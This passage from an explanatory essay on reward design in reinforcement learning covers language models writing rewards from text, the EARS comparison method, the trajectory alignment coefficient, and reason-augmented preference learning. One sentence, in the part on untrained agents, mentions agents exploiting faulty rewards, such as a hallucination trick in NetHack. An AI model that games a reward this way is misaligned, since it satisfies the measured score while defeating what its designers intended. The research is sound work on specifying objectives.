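The description of "traffic, balanced" leaves out a different detail, which is that the formula adds up the penalty for following too closely over all the cars the agent controls. The description correctly gives this penalty a tenth of the weight of the speed score, which never exceeds 1 however many cars there are. If ten cars were all touching the car in front, the weighted penalties would add up to 1 and cancel a perfect speed score. With ten cars, averaging the penalty instead of adding it up would make it ten times too small.

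Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not trace the poor results to particular lines of Gemini's code, so these are only likely causes. The true objectives are also open to criticism. The realistic description of "traffic, speed" includes a request to avoid collisions, which the formula omits. Almost anyone would prefer the description, but the coefficient measures only agreement with the formula.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

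The proposed alternative, EARS (Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification), has a model compare outcomes instead of choosing weights. "Experience-free" means that the agent does not have to act in the environment while the reward is being designed, as it does in Eureka.

EARS first has two language models hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They list objectives that people might have, drop those that the available data cannot measure, and write a short program to compute a feature for each of the rest. For the pandemic, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the restrictions. The models also guess the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over an episode.

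An imagined trajectory is a list of such totals, drawn at random from the guessed ranges. A judge compares two of these lists at a time, and a program searches for weights consistent with all of the judge's answers.

Suppose episode A has totals of 0.5 for critical cases and 20 for severity, while episode B has 0.2 and 60. If the judge prefers A, an extra 0.3 in critical cases is less bad than an extra 40 in severity, so one unit of critical cases is worth at most 133 units of severity. If the judge also prefers an episode with 0.2 and 40 to episode A, one unit of critical cases is worth at least 67 units of severity. The true pandemic formulas use a ratio of 100.

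Shi and Knox narrow down the weights in a similar way. In EARS, the two episodes differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. To choose a pair, the program finds the lowest and highest difference in return that the remaining weights allow:

$$\ell = \min_{w}\, w\cdot(\Phi_1 - \Phi_2), \qquad u = \max_{w}\, w\cdot(\Phi_1 - \Phi_2)$$

Here $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are the two lists of totals. If $\ell$ and $u$ are both positive or both negative, the same episode scores higher under all the remaining weights, so the question would be uninformative. Otherwise, the program prioritises pairs with a large gap between $\ell$ and $u$.

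To compare EARS with direct reward writing, the researchers had Gemini answer the questions using the same descriptions as before. Gemini answered each question three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

| Objective | EARS, realistic description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, basic | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost | 0.89 | 0.95 |
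| Traffic, balanced | about 0 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The largest gain was on "insulin, health", where the coefficient rose from 0.27 to 0.85 with one description and from 0.21 to 0.84 with the other. A coefficient of 0.85 corresponds to agreement on about 92% of pairs. Both methods used the same model and text, so the text must have been good enough to produce a fairly accurate reward, although Gemini failed to produce one when it wrote the code directly. The realistic description contains no weights, so Gemini probably used general knowledge about blood sugar to judge the comparisons.

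For the political pandemic objective, EARS reached 0.32 with the detailed description, while direct writing scored below 0.2. With the realistic description, neither method got above 0.45. The features were not the main obstacle, because EARS reached 0.73 when a program answered 2,000 comparisons according to the true objective, with some random errors. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted the program to the same trajectories they used for scoring. Still, the gap suggests that much of the objective was lost in the description or in Gemini's interpretation of it.

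With the realistic description in "traffic, balanced", EARS did worse than direct writing, at about 0 compared with 0.27. Many different weights fit the description's "a sweet spot" between speed, comfort and safe gaps. If Gemini treated tailgating as a serious danger, a reading the text encourages, its judgments would often have differed from a formula that subtracts at most 0.1 per car. EARS also adds up weighted features, while the true reward drops to zero after a collision, whatever the other terms are.

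The choice of features mattered a great deal. In another test with simulated answers, the researchers skipped the conversation between the two models and used the simulator's raw quantities as features. The coefficient fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on "insulin, health" and from 0.71 to 0.07 on "insulin, cost". Many of the raw quantities are unrelated to any objective, and the program wasted questions on them.

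No person wrote a description or answered a comparison in these experiments. Random totals can also describe impossible situations, such as hospitals full of critical cases in a city with no infections. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, which presents an earlier method, generates hypothetical behaviour using a model of the environment learned from recorded data. This should make the examples more plausible, but it requires the recordings.

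The researchers also did not train any agents with the new rewards, because training in these simulations takes a lot of computation. The 500 test trajectories came from agents learning from the true reward, so they probably don't include the tricks an agent might discover while exploiting a faulty reward, such as the hallucination trick in NetHack. A coefficient of 0.95 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent trained with the new reward would behave well.

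### Helping people choose and tune rewards

A person who cannot write a reward function may still be able to rank a dozen videos, and the coefficient then measures how well a proposed reward fits that ranking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. The participants were 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who worked on the same food-and-water grid game that Booth and colleagues had used.

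Participants saw 12 trajectories that a domain expert had supposedly ranked, then chose between pairs of reward functions. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of the participants did no better than guessing. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked correctly 93% of the time. Adding a diagram of the two rankings raised this to 95%.

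The "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, which the researchers also used to judge which reward was better. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes, and the coefficient would reflect them. But the expert might not have to rank many trajectories. In this game, coefficients based on 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with coefficients based on 1,200.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in each of 148 pairs of videos. All participants could see the returns their weights gave these landings, and six also saw the coefficient.

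Agents trained with those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 points, which is what one near-perfect reward and four complete failures would produce. The coefficient saved little work, since participants who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

The researchers therefore also trained reward models to maximise the coefficient directly. Counting pairs gives a training algorithm no gradual improvement to follow, so they replaced the count with a smooth function. For two trajectories with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, the loss is

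$$1 - y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the function reacts to small differences. This loss never exceeds 2. Under the usual Bradley–Terry loss, a single comparison that the person got wrong can cost far more, for example about 10 if the returns differ by 10. A few careless answers therefore do less damage here. On three simulated control tasks, the new loss worked at least as well as the usual one, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 it captured differences in driving style more clearly.

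### Adding a reason to a preference

A comparison shows which outcome a person prefers but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model can fit all these answers by favouring red, and it will then choose the wrong box when the large one is blue.

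Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each preference, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers $\psi$, and another network turns the trajectory into a list $\phi$ of the same length. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

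Suppose two numbers represent each box, the first for size and the second for redness. The large red box is (1, 1), the small blue one is (0, 0) and the reason is (1, 0). The part of the large red box that matches the reason is (1, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1). Training requires the first part to account for the preference, so none of the preference is attributed to redness. When the robot later chooses between a large blue box and a small red one, it picks the large one.

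Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which size and colour were correlated during training and the pairing was swapped afterwards. They also tested whether reasons learned on some Meta-World tasks carried over to a new one. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions changed, and policies that performed up to twice as well on new tasks.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people chose their reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". After 350 comparisons, the researchers added the learned reward to the task reward of a simulated off-road robot, and its success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. But the lower figure is for a robot that received no human feedback, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reasons helped or the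 preferences alone would have been enough. A fixed list also covers only the reasons its designers thought of.

### What listeners can infer

The failures in these experiments fit general limits of written descriptions. A description can omit a condition, as the detailed description of "insulin, health" omits the ideal blood sugar level. It can also omit the weights given to different goals, as a request for "a sweet spot" does. A phrase can be ambiguous, like "the average speed", which could cover all the cars or only those the agent controls. The meaning of words such as "low", "strict" and "safe" depends on context, so an infection rate that seems low in the middle of an epidemic might cause alarm a year later.

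A summary conveys even less of an objective than a full description does. In their overview of the tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the basic pandemic objective encourages strict restrictions even when infection rates are low. But the formula penalises strictness at every step, and it differs from the political version only in having no extra penalty for tightening restrictions early.

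One counterargument is that people rarely state everything they want and usually understand one another anyway. AIhub, a website about AI research, gives the example of walking into a room and seeing an elaborate house of cards. A visitor doesn't need to be told to be careful, because the cards could not be standing unless someone had taken trouble over them. The researchers behind the example built an algorithm that makes a similar inference. From the simulator's record of a single state, in which a simulated cheetah balances on its front leg, the algorithm learned a policy that keeps the cheetah balanced, without a reward function or human supervision.

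This kind of inference relies on the scene, so it can't recover a wish that has left no visible trace. Gemini's success with the realistic description of "insulin, health" is closer to how a listener interprets words, because Gemini filled in trade-offs that the description didn't specify. But background knowledge works best for ordinary wishes. Most people want a patient to be healthy, so a listener who fills the gaps with common assumptions will usually get that objective right. Someone with an unusual objective, such as spending as little as possible on a patient's treatment, has to state it explicitly.

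A system can also ask users what they want instead of guessing. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model leads each user through a conversation in which they criticise examples of an agent's behaviour and work out what they prefer. A second model then uses the conversation to judge new behaviour. In studies with 30 participants, this second model was 9% to 12% more accurate than the same kind of judge without the conversation. Unlike the tests of EARS, these studies involved real people with their own preferences.

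Another option is to let the user, rather than the language model, decide the trade-off. *Balancing Act* (2024) does this for restless bandits, which are planning problems such as deciding which of many patients should get a limited number of check-up calls. A language model proposes reward functions, and a separate program chooses among them using the user's chosen rule for weighing competing interests, such as one that favours the greatest total benefit or the worst-off group. The reward functions chosen this way were more effective and better balanced than those chosen by a language model alone. The user no longer has to rely on the model's interpretation of a word like "fair", but does have to understand the rules well enough to pick one.
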